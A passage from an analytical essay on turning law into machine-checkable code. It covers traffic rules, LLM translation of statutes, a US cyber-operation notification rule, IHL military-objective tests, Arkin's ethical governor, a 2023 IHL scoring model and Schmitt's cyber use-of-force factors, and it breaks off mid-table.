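Traffic law is closer to the military problem, because a machine has to apply it to a scene that keeps changing. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. They call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", so much of the work in this field consists of replacing words with measurements. A duty to keep a safe distance can become:

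`gap > v₁r + v₁²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂`

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car, r is its driver's reaction time and b₁ is its braking rate, while v₂ and b₂ are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, a one-second reaction time requires a gap of more than 30 metres. The formula is a good substitute for "safe" because everyone agrees that the distance is meant to prevent a collision, and physics can be used to calculate how much distance that takes.

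Each of these encodings covers a limited part of the road network. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists separate papers on interstates and intersections. Rules that work alone may also conflict when a vehicle has to obey all of them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running several encoded rules from the UK Highway Code in parallel to find possible conflicts. The same check would be useful for rules of engagement, which commanders add to and amend during a war.

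### Language models as translators

Encoding by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Several groups have therefore tried having large language models write the code. The error rates are hard to compare because the groups count different things as errors.

The easiest test is whether the code is syntactically valid. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for turning French tax law into Catala code. GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid code 88.8% of the time, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). Valid code can still misstate the law. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a Claude model turned legal reasoning problems into code for an automatic solver. After a repair step, all of its code was valid, but 25.5% of the answers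 were wrong.

Such mistakes can be hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial with a model from January 2024, in which three of four translated statements ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One of them, about a satellite, used a distance function that ignores altitude, so a point 400 kilometres up counted as zero metres from the ground beneath it. Newer models translate better, but a reviewer would still have to run a test case with a known answer to catch this kind of error.

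Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models encode the same ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for sets of facts on which two encodings give different outcomes. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half gave different outcomes for at least one set of facts. On the AI Act's ban on inferring people's race from biometric data, four models' encodings applied an exception to all law-enforcement use, while four applied it only to data that the police had lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same exception, so neither reading was a simple mistake, but each model's code adopted one of them with no indication that the legal question was open.

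One disagreement did come from a mistake, which would be serious in a military checker. An EU directive on consumer contracts makes the seller prove that a term was individually negotiated. Kimi K2.5 turned this rule about proof into an extra condition for protecting the consumer. If a model did the same to IHL's presumption of civilian status, the checker would protect a building whose status was in doubt only after somebody had proved an extra fact about it.

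Comparing encodings cannot reveal errors that all the models share. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) instead translates a rule into logic, back into prose and into logic again, then compares the two logical versions. This check also misses errors when the same misreading appears in both versions.

Bae's November 2026 test suggests that current models can reproduce a given reading of the law very accurately. When Bae supplied exactly the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote code that agreed with Bae's own encoding in 98.9% of cases, so grading the model only against that encoding would have given an error rate of about 1%. But the code agreed with the companies' disclosures in only 89.0% of cases, about the same as Bae's encoding did. Much of that gap probably comes from facts that the code lacked, such as who owned each company, and some may come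 from errors in the disclosures. Some of it reflects doubt about the law, because the transitional clause has two plausible readings. They give different results in 189 cases, and the disclosures supported Bae's choice in 130 of them.

The selection of texts still mattered for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models. Bae tested it on companies that the transitional clause covered. When the supplied texts included the clause, the model's code matched 93.5% of the disclosures for 2015. When Bae supplied a fixed list of main provisions without the clause, it matched 34.8%.

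A model could draft most of the code for A's rulebook within hours, and lawyers could spend their time on the choices it contains. They would have less to test the code against than Bae had, because armed forces keep most targeting decisions secret and seldom publish the legal reasoning behind them. Testers would mainly be comparing the code with the views of the lawyers who had approved it.

### An easy rule: the deadline for telling Congress

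In simplified form, the duty to notify in section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code becomes:

```
sensitive(op) if
    by_US_armed_forces(op)
    and (offensive(op) or defensive(op))
    and intended_cyber_effect_against(op, y)
    and (country(y) or foreign_terrorist_organisation(y))
    and not (in_hostilities(US, y) and publicly_acknowledged(US, y))
    and (determined_risky(op) or secretary_includes(op))

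must_notify(defence_committees, op, by = end(op) + 48h) if
    sensitive(op)
    and not covert_action(op)
    and not (training(op) and affected_states_consent(op))
```

| Predicate | Kind | Server case |
|---|---|---|
| US armed forces carry it out | Computable from records | Yes |
| It is offensive or defensive | Computable from records | Offensive |
| It is intended to have a cyber effect against a country | Computable from records for B, a legal judgement for C | Yes for B, unclear for C |
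| The US is in hostilities with that country | A legal judgement, though an easy one in open war | Yes for B, no for C |
| The US has publicly acknowledged this | Computable from records | Yes for B |
| Somebody has determined that it is risky, or the Secretary includes it | Computable from records | Depends on the file |
| It is a covert action, or an exercise with consent | Computable from records | No |
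| The 48 hours have passed | Computable from records | Depends on the log |

The code returns no duty to notify when it is run on B alone. But the duty would apply if A's lawyers decided that installing tools on the rented computer is an intended effect against C, and the file listed the chance of political retaliation as medium. If the operation then ended at 02:00 on 3 March (an invented time), the notice would be due by 02:00 on 5 March.

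Some of these predicates are much easier to evaluate because of how the drafters worded them. The statute applies when an operation "is determined to" have a medium or high probability of political retaliation, so the program only has to look up the judgement that staff recorded in the assessment. If the statute instead depended on whether C will retaliate, the program would have to predict that, which no program can do reliably.

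Writing code for even this rule exposes problems that a reader could miss. The statute requires notice "promptly" as well as within 48 hours, but the code can test only the 48-hour limit. The condition about hostilities could grammatically apply to countries alone or to terrorist organisations as well, and the code above assumes it applies to both. An operation can also become reportable because of its actual collateral effects. If the staff discover those effects on the third day, the deadline has already passed, and section 395 has no provision for that. The meaning of "hostilities" has also been disputed. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American air operations over Libya did not qualify. Congress also renumbered the section in 2018, amended its definition in 2019 and rewrote it in 2021, so an auditor examining an older operation would need an older version of the code.

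A lawyer could settle the open points in an afternoon, and the program could then run for years with only occasional corrections.

### A hard rule: what counts as a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I contains the two-part test for military objectives. Article 52(3) deals with doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is in military use. The attacker must then presume that it is not. Together they are shorter than the notification rule:

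```
forbidden(attack_on(x), t) if not military_objective(x, t)

military_objective(x, t) if
    (nature(x) or location(x, t) or purpose(x, t) or use(x, t))
    and effective_contribution(x, t)
    and definite_advantage(attack_on(x), t)

presume not use(x, t) if
    normally_civilian(x) and doubt(use(x, t))
```

Each of the first four predicates is true when x has the corresponding kind of connection with military action. The letter t stands for the time of the attack, because the treaty's test depends on the circumstances at that time.

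A's encoder would adjust this to the American reading of custom, which uses a similar definition but also covers objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort. This extension makes no difference to army fuel. Until July 2023, the *Law of War Manual* denied that custom contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, so an American rulebook written in 2022 would have had no equivalent of the last two lines. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

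| Predicate | Kind | Server case |
|---|---|---|
| Nature: the object is inherently military | Computable from records | No, it is an ordinary server |
| Location: its site matters to military action | Estimable | Probably not |
| Purpose: the enemy intends to put it to military use | Estimable | Not needed, since the army uses it already |
| Use: the enemy now uses it for military action | Computable from records, if they are current | Yes, the fuel schedule is on it |
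| The contribution is effective | Legal judgement | Probably, if deliveries depend on the schedule |
| Size of the advantage | Estimable | Hours of delay to fuel deliveries |
| The advantage is definite | Legal judgement | Depends on B's fuel stocks and A's plans |
| Normally civilian | Legal judgement | Unclear, since servers have no single normal use |
| Doubt | Legal judgement | Little about the server, more about some of its files |

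The logical structure took a few lines, and any competent programmer could get it roughly right. Nearly all the difficulty, and most of the legal work, is in deciding whether predicates such as `definite_advantage` are true. Suppose that wiping the server would delay fuel by six hours (an invented figure). If B's front-line units hold two days' supply, the delay may achieve nothing, and a lawyer could reasonably find no definite advantage. If the same units are nearly out of fuel on the eve of an offensive, the advantage is plain. The code is the same in both cases, and its result depends on the value someone enters for `definite_advantage`.

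An encoder could break the predicate down further, as the nationality team did when it replaced "settled in the United Kingdom" with the act's own definition. But the Protocol doesn't define "definite". The encoder could instead write a threshold, such as a delay of at least four hours, and the program would then run without a lawyer. That threshold would be a new rule that no state had adopted, and a bad one, because a four-hour delay can be decisive or worthless depending on the day. "Definite" has what philosophers of law call open texture, meaning that its application to some new cases is unsettled. A programmer might also replace "doubt" with a threshold, presuming civilian use whenever the estimated probability of military use falls below 90%, but the programmer would have chosen that figure, because the treaty gives none.

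Missing information causes the same problem here as it did with the abandoned infant. In the code above, negation as failure errs towards protection, because a server that the program cannot show to be a military objective stays off limits. In the hospital rule, it errs against protection. If the agent never found the blood software, the program cannot prove that the server serves a hospital, so negation as failure treats the server as not serving one. The encoder therefore has to decide what a lack of evidence means for each predicate. A predicate such as `serves` needs a third value, *unknown*, which leads to escalation or a further search of the disk.

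The qualified answers of 1983 partly solve the problem of predicates that remain legal judgements. The software could evaluate everything else and give a conditional answer, that the server is a military objective if its contribution to fuel deliveries is effective and a six-hour delay is a definite military advantage. The nationality program could assume that Peter was of good character and let an official check later. A checker cannot make such an assumption before a wipe, so it would have to escalate the case to an officer. The officer would then have two specific questions to answer, with the relevant records attached, instead of having to apply the whole of Article 52.

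## What have designs for lawful autonomous weapons shown?

An officer still has to complete a conditional answer. Some researchers have tried to remove that step by designing weapons that would apply the whole law of targeting themselves, including the rules that call for judgement. Two of these designs are detailed enough to work through by hand. One is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. The other is a set of formulas that a group in Amsterdam and The Hague published in 2023.

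### The ethical governor

The US Army Research Office funded the governor as part of a three-year project. In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) hoped that robots with a governor might act more humanely than people do under severe stress. In the project's online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public, 56% of respondents thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The governor is essentially a device for refusing, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The respondents were mostly young Western men with a liking for technology, so the results are weak evidence of wider opinion.

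Arkin's ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. It sits between a robot's control system, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. It either lets a lethal action through or suppresses it. If it suppresses the action, it reports the broken constraint to the robot's planner and the operator. These outcomes correspond to a checker's *allow* and *deny*. The design has no equivalent of *escalate*, although it lets an operator override a constraint.

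Each constraint is a record with several fields. The one for cultural property looked like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Attacks on cultural property are forbidden, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | The target is discriminated AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

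"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target as an enemy. Another field sorts constraints into classes, such as proportionality, so that the program can apply them in order. The laws of war go into long-term memory, and the designers wanted any change to that memory to require permission from two people. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory.

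The program turns sensor readings, mission orders and outside intelligence into statements such as "target within kill zone", then compares them with the active constraints. It does this in a fixed order:

1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that someone has accepted responsibility, and that the target is sufficiently discriminated.
2. It tests every prohibition. If any of them applies, the robot holds its fire.
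3. It tests the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Unless at least one applies, the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep civilian harm within a set limit. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

The third step is stricter than IHL, which does not make an attack unlawful merely because nobody ordered it. Requiring an order gives some protection if someone encoding the rules forgets a prohibition, but much less when the orders are broad. For example, the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies to every enemy convoy, including any that the forgotten prohibition would have protected.

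The limit in the fourth step depends on the target's "military necessity", a priority from 1 to 5. The designers filled in this table with hypothetical values:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
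| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The table replaces the legal term "excessive" with 20 cells, and someone has to decide what goes in each. The bottom row would be hard to defend legally because it permits high collateral damage with no upper limit, whereas under IHL civilian harm matters however valuable the target is.

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards any release position that would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from each of the others and keeps the least harmful. If that harm is within the limit, the search ends. Otherwise, the program repeats these steps with a less effective weapon.

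### A cemetery and a convoy

The team demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The team set the drone's control system to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery was inside a zone where the drone had permission to attack, but the program classified it as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the first table applied and the governor blocked the attack.

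The law is less clear-cut than the encoded rule. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, which the United States has joined, protects property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". Only a few cemeteries would qualify. Even then, the treaty lets a state waive the protection where military necessity imperatively requires it, while the encoded rule has no exceptions. The rule also forbids attacks on any target *near* a landmark, but soldiers don't become legally immune by standing beside a monument, although an attacker must take precautions and take any damage to the monument into account. The potential harm to civilian mourners might have been a better legal reason to hold fire, but the prohibition ended the evaluation before the program could weigh that harm.

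Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following abstract rules is far more demanding than people tend to realise, and lists among the main difficulties that words vary in meaning. The meaning of "cultural property", for example, changes from treaty to treaty.

If the attack was lawful, the governor produced a false alarm. There are still good reasons for a government to ban bombing funerals, but such a ban would be a rule of engagement, which that government could lift. The constraint was labeled as coming from the laws of war, so a commander reading the refusal would think that nobody could lift the ban.

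In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and one required the drone to engage convoys. The target had a necessity level of 2, so the governor could accept low collateral damage. The hypothetical weapon data gave the GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of neutralising a small convoy, the Hellfire 20% and the drone's chain gun 2%. The program rejected release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and permitted the attack.

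The program never tried the Hellfire, because the search ends at the first acceptable weapon, so the governor minimised harm only among release positions for the bomb. In the same weapon data, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet, and the bomb within 2,000 feet. If each missile had an independent 20% chance of stopping the convoy, the four together would have had a 59% chance. IHL would not necessarily require the drone to use the missiles, since an attacker need not accept a much lower chance of success. But the duty to take feasible precautions extends to the choice of weapon, so someone has to compare the two.

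### What the simulation took for granted

Both scenarios depend on the robot correctly identifying its target as an enemy. The designers called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research and believed technology would eventually make it possible. In their design, the sensors attach a certainty score to each identification, and the governor compares the score with a threshold that people set before the mission. The designers left open how the program would combine this score with outside intelligence. The simulator also gave the governor the locations of the hospital, the apartments and the taxi.

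The governor would also fail if it relied on an outdated record like the one for Minab. Raising the certainty threshold might not help, because an old record can have a high certainty score if nobody has marked it as doubtful.

According to Arkin's final report, the project tested the governor in simulation. The demonstration showed that a program could apply encoded constraints to a simulated drone, block an attack and report the reason. It could not show how often a real drone would wrongly permit or block an attack, because the simulator supplied the facts on which those decisions depend.

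### What came after the governor

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces several later designs to the governor. Winfield and colleagues proposed a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each possible action and then filters out the unacceptable actions. Dennis and colleagues applied formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification. Such a proof would help rule out programming errors, but it wouldn't have helped in the cemetery, where the program correctly applied a rule that was wrong.

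Newer governors combine explicit rules with risk estimates learned from data. One, described in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), controls robots that handle objects. Civilian work of this kind still tends not to produce a working system. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that research on such rules has concentrated on writing and verifying them and left implementation and testing largely unexplored.

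*Mechanical Conscience* also notes that governors check single actions or short plans, whereas its own design keeps a running total of how far a system has strayed from acceptable behaviour. This difference matters for cyber operations. An agent looking for B's server might scan a network, copy a password and log in to another machine. Each step could pass on its own, even if together they took the agent through a water company's control system.

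### A model based on the targeting cycle

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) tried to build the law into the design of an autonomous device from the start. They object that Arkin's work focuses more on moral reasoning than legal reasoning and has no way to connect its rules to machine learning. Their own framework is theoretical, but others could put it into a drone, a missile or an advisory program.

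They began with NATO's targeting procedure, which they divide into six stages, and noted which legal tests belong to each:

| Stage | Legal tests |
|---|---|
| Analyse the goals | None |
| Analyse possible targets | Distinction, and the choice of the least harmful target under Article 57(3) |
| Analyse the available weapons and methods | Proportionality, minimising harm, banned weapons |
| Match weapons to targets | Repeat the earlier tests in more detail |
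| Carry out the attack | Keep repeating them, and stop if a test fails |
| Assess the result | Record violations and assign responsibility |

The framework separates perception from law. The perception part lists the available options, predicts their results and scores them, and it can use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. The legal part consists of explicit rules, so an investigator can see which test an option failed. Each test is a separate module, and a commander can delegate some tests to the machine and keep the rest. The framework is therefore useful even to an armed force that would never let a machine choose a target.

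But the framework depends on the perception part recognising unlawful targets and removing them before the formulas run. The formulas therefore take the judgement about distinction, the rule that mattered at Minab, as an input. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this would require sophisticated recognition, and expect early success only in easier tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

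### The formulas

An option is a combination of a target, a weapon and a way of using it. The model gives every possible result r of an option two scores. One measures military advantage (MA). The other (Civ) measures how well civilians fare and is inversely proportional to the harm they suffer, so a higher Civ means less harm. The model weights each score by the probability of the result and adds them up:

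`expected score = Σ P(r) × score(r)`

The legal tests use these expected scores. In simplified notation, with d for the option under test, they are:

```
1  Article 57(3):    no other option has the same MA and a higher Civ
2  Proportionality:  MA(d) ≤ p × Civ(d)
3  Minimisation:     MA(d) × Civ(d) ≥ MA(e) × Civ(e), for every option e
4  Goals:            each score of d reaches the commander's minimum
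5  Treaties:         d involves no forbidden weapon or method
6  Available:        d passes tests 1 to 5
```

The proportionality coefficient, p, sets how much harm is excessive for a given advantage. If several options pass, a seventh formula ranks them by military advantage.

Formula 1 departs slightly from the treaty because it requires two targets to offer the same advantage, while Article 57(3) requires only a "similar" one. If one target scored 6.00 and another 6.01, the formula would not compare them, however much more harm one attack would do. A companion paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, uses "approximately equal". That is closer to the law, but a programmer would still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

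### Three ways to stop the fuel

Suppose A wants to delay fuel deliveries to B's army. It can delete the fuel schedule, wipe the whole server, or use tear gas to drive B's soldiers out of the fuel depot. The United States has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids using riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare.

All the scores below are invented. Civ is 30 divided by the harm, p is 0.5, and the commander's minimum is 5 for both MA and Civ.

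| | Delete schedule | Wipe server | Tear gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage (MA) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Harm | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Civ | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Formula 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Formula 2 | Pass (6 ≤ 7.5) | Fail (6 > 3) | Fail (8 > 7.5) |
| Formula 3 | Fail (90) | Fail (36) | Pass (120) |
| Formula 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Formula 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Formula 6 | Not available | Not available | Not available |

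The model rejects everything, even though deleting the schedule does little harm, brings a clear advantage and breaks no treaty. A's government does not accept Article 57(3) as customary law, so its lawyers might switch off Formula 1, but the result would be the same.

There is an error in Formula 2. Tear gas and deletion cause the same harm, and tear gas brings more advantage, yet only tear gas fails the proportionality test. That is the wrong way round, because a greater advantage can only make the same harm easier to justify. The inequality appears in this form in the publisher's own PDF, so it is not a fault in copying. Kwik and colleagues have it the right way round in the companion paper:

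`harm ÷ MA ≤ p`

In this version, deletion scores 0.33 and tear gas 0.25, so both pass. The wipe scores 0.83 and fails. The mistake in the 2023 article probably arose when its authors replaced harm with Civ, which falls as harm rises. With this Civ scale, the correct formula would be `MA × Civ ≥ 30 ÷ p`, which requires a product of at least 60.

The deletion still fails if Formula 2 is corrected. Formula 3 compares each option with all the others, including those that use banned weapons. Tear gas has the highest product, so it is the only option that passes, but Formula 5 excludes it, leaving no options. The model runs its legal tests separately and combines the results only at the end, so tear gas isn't removed before Formula 3 makes its comparison. The companion paper's minimisation test also compares each option with all the others.

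Kwik and colleagues expect a weapons review to remove banned weapons long before anyone plans an attack. They include the treaty test as a safeguard in case one gets through. The fault would therefore be rare, but it would occur in the very situation the safeguard is meant for. The model would err on the side of caution, blocking a lawful attack but not allowing the gas.

The commander's goals can cause the same fault without any banned weapon. Suppose A could also send the depot a false message that delays one lorry, with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 0.1. Its Civ and its product would both be 300, putting it far ahead under Formula 3. It would then fail Formula 4, because its advantage is below the minimum of 5, and the list would again be empty. Zurek and colleagues take an empty list to mean that no attack can meet both the commander's goals and IHL. That would be false here, because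 deleting the schedule meets both.

The treaty problem is easy to fix by having the program remove banned options before comparing the rest. The goals need more care, because if the program also began by removing every option below the commander's minimum for them, a commander could set that minimum high enough to eliminate all the less harmful options before the program looked for the least harmful one. A lawyer would therefore have to approve the minimum as well as the formulas.

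The way the model averages its scores may cause a more dangerous problem. If Civ is literally the inverse of harm, as the article states, the model can rate a gamble with patients' lives as safer than a small, certain harm. Suppose there is an even chance that the hospital has a working backup. The wipe does a harm of 1 with the backup and 100 without it, so the expected harm is 50.5. But the model averages the corresponding Civ scores, 30 and 0.3, to get 15.15. That is slightly better than the 15 it gives to deleting the schedule, which does a certain harm of 2. Averaging the harm itself would avoid this.

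*Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), from the same institutes, revisits how to combine uncertainty with the scores. A's lawyers could find faults of this kind by trying a few invented options, without access to the software.

### Where the scores would come from

Zurek and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is scoring the options for harm and military advantage, not the reasoning that follows. Under the corrected Formula 2, the wipe fails with a harm score of 5 but would pass with a score of 3. That difference could depend on how seriously someone regards a two-hour delay to transfusions, which the formulas do not assess.

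They suggest two ways to produce the scores. A programmer could write a formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the number of people and buildings nearby, as existing systems for estimating collateral damage do. Alternatively, people could score many possible results by hand, and a machine-learning program could learn to predict their scores.

The people doing the scoring would agree on some comparisons. As Zurek and colleagues observe, every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. But commanders may reasonably disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside. The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker could have made the same judgement, which allows more than one answer. A program trained on everyone's scores would produce a single number, even where those scores differed widely.

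Somebody must also choose the coefficient p, since no treaty specifies its value. The wipe is disproportionate if p is 0.5 but acceptable if p is 0.9. With any fixed coefficient, ten times the advantage would always justify ten times the harm, with no upper limit, which few lawyers would accept without argument. The governor's table avoids a constant ratio by using steps, but its top level has no limit either. Both designs also assume that harm and advantage can be compared numerically.

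Zurek and colleagues also consider having a commander supply the scores instead. The software would then apply the same threshold every time and could compare hundreds of options, which a tired planner might not do. But the commander would already have made most of the difficult judgements. If a machine produces the scores, people still influence them indirectly by writing the formula or labelling the training data. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to human control.

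### Experiments and later models

The group's experiments support the legal half of the design more than the perception half. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presents a formal model and its experimental verification. Zurek and colleagues cite this work as verifying some of their legal tests, but they leave to future work an experiment on whether anyone can obtain the scoring functions.

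*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) proposes a weighting model for software that advises commanders. The model combines narrower scores, such as those for ground gained and disruption to the enemy, into an overall score for military advantage. The paper also raises the problem of reconciling such a model with the "reasonable commander" standard.

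According to the Asser Institute (2023), Taylor Woodcock, who co-wrote the working paper, later concluded that decision-support systems lacked the capacity for the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. Her view carries some weight because she had helped to design such a system. However, it describes the systems of 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then.

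Other researchers have tried to avoid a single cut-off. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others. One of its two models classifies an attack as proportional or disproportional, and the other assigns it a degree of proportionality. The second would suit a checker better, since the checker could escalate intermediate cases. Its developers would still need examples that people had already classified, or experts willing to estimate the probabilities.

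No armed force is publicly known to have adopted the ethical governor or the 2023 model. Kwik and colleagues note that militaries may be developing comparable systems and would probably keep them confidential. If so, outside lawyers could not check whether an inequality in the code is reversed, or find out what value a government chose for p.

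## Can the thresholds in cyber law be calculated?

The law on cyber operations has thresholds, such as the points at which an operation becomes a use of force or an armed attack. *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* (Schmitt, 2017) comes closest to a ready-made algorithm for applying them. It is a guide to *Tallinn Manual 2.0* by the director of the manual's project, and it contains two flowcharts, one for a state responding to a hostile cyber operation in peacetime and one for cyber attacks during armed conflict. Schmitt meant the flowcharts to guide government lawyers and warns that a real incident may not fit them.

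### Responding in peacetime

If someone abroad attacks A's networks, A's lawyer starts the peacetime chart by deciding whether the operation was an armed attack, because only an armed attack entitles A to defend itself with force. The manual's experts agreed on the clear cases. An operation that causes physical damage or injury is a use of force, and one that causes significant damage or injury is also an armed attack. Giving a group malware and training it to use it against another state is a use of force, but merely funding the group isn't.

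Most cyber operations don't injure anyone or break anything. The legal test for these is "scale and effects", a phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Schmitt calls this standard accurate as law but "of little practical use", and leaves it to states to define it through what they do and say. A programmer could therefore encode the extreme cases but not the ones in between.

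If the operation was an armed attack, A's lawyer next considers whether it is still going on or imminent. Schmitt treats an attack as imminent when the attacker has the ability and the intention to carry it out, and the victim would lose its chance of an effective defence by waiting. Force is no longer lawful once the attack is over, unless A reasonably expects the same campaign to continue.

The lawyer then identifies the attacker. If it is a state, A may use whatever force is necessary and proportionate to stop the attack. If it is an independent group operating from another country, A may use force under the chart only when that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. If it is an individual acting for no state, the chart treats the attack as a matter for the police. The experts disagreed about both groups and individuals, but the chart shows only one answer for each. Users of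 code copied from it would not know that these two legal questions are still open.

When an operation falls below the level of an armed attack, a state may plead necessity, which lets it do something otherwise unlawful to protect an "essential interest" from grave and imminent peril. The response must be the only adequate means of protection and must not put another state in similar peril. The wording of this test is settled, but the result depends on the circumstances. Schmitt writes that an attack on software for routine medical appointments would not meet the test, while one on blood banks during a natural disaster arguably would. A checker couldn't rely only on the government's list of critical infrastructure, because being listed doesn't make a system essential under international law.

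If A cannot rely on necessity, it may be able to take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts that are allowed in order to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. They cannot be a punishment, they must be proportionate to the injury, and A must give notice first if feasible. The original operation must also be attributable to a state and breach an obligation owed to A. The breach could be a violation of A's sovereignty, although states disagree about that rule.

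Attributing a cyber operation to a state requires finding out who carried it out and then deciding whether the state is legally responsible for their actions. Under firm legal rules, a state is responsible for its armed forces and intelligence agencies even when they exceed their orders. For private hackers, the usual test is whether the state had "effective control" of the specific operation, and supplying money, malware or training isn't enough.

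If no state is responsible for the operation itself, A may still have a claim against the country the operation came from, provided that country knew about it and failed to take feasible steps to stop it. Otherwise A can use only law enforcement and retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats.

### The Schmitt factors

Schmitt had proposed a way to deal with the middle cases in 1999. It was a list of seven factors likely to influence whether states call an operation a use of force. Schmitt, in *Cyber Operations in International Law*, a chapter from 2010, explains them as follows:

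- **Severity:** how much harm the operation does, and for how long. Physical harm to people or property is enough on its own, and minor inconvenience never is.
- **Immediacy:** how soon the effects appear. Slow effects leave time for diplomacy.
- **Directness:** how closely the effects follow from the act, without other causes in between.
- **Invasiveness:** how far the operation penetrates secure systems. This needs care, because espionage is highly invasive but is not a use of force.
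- **Measurability:** how easily a state can identify and count the effects.
- **Presumptive legitimacy:** whether the act is of a kind that international law generally permits, such as propaganda.
- **Responsibility:** how closely a state was involved.

The *Tallinn Manual* renamed the last factor "state involvement" and added an eighth factor, military character, meaning the operation's connection with military operations. The list isn't exhaustive, and a government may also consider the political climate or the identity of the attacker.

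The factors work well on extreme cases. The National Academies' *Views on the Use of Force in Cyberspace* describes two of Schmitt's examples. An attack that disables air traffic control in bad weather and causes an airliner to crash is a use of force. An attack on a university network that disrupts military research is not, because nobody is hurt and any effect on the battlefield is remote and depends on many other things. Foltz, writing in *Joint Force Quarterly*, applied the factors to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and broadly agreed with the emerging consensus that it was a use of force, though the physical damage made this an easy case.

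The 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia were harder to assess. They came after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, and stopped it from collecting taxes and paying benefits, but caused no deaths, injuries or physical damage. Schmitt found the effects severe, immediate and direct, though difficult to quantify, and concluded that the attacks arguably reached the threshold if a state was responsible. His assessment does not show how he weighed this difficulty against the other factors. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) concluded that a holistic assessment seemed unavoidable for operations with no physical equivalent.

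The factors also predict how states will react, rather than defining what the law forbids. A score based on them is therefore a forecast, with little evidence to test it against. Governments have seldom identified the state behind an operation with certainty, and they may avoid the words "use of force" for fear of escalation. Waxman (2011), in *Cyber Attacks as “Force” under UN Charter Article 2(4)*, also expects states to have difficulty agreeing because their cyber capabilities and vulnerabilities differ. A state that is good at attacking networks may want a higher threshold than one that depends heavily on them.

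### Scoring two attacks on the Washington Metro

In *Measured Responses to Cyber Attacks Using Schmitt Analysis*, Michael, Wingfield and Wijesekera (2003) assigned numbers to the factors. They imagined two terrorist attacks on the Washington Metro at rush hour. In the first, terrorists release a chemical gas. In the second, terrorists abroad go through the Metro's administrative computers to attack the automatic train protection system with malicious code.

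In *A new strategy for improving cyber-attacks evaluation*, Pipyros, Thraskias and colleagues reproduce the scores and weights from that earlier work and add the eighth factor. A higher score means the attack looks more like a use of force.

| Factor | Weight | Gas | Code |
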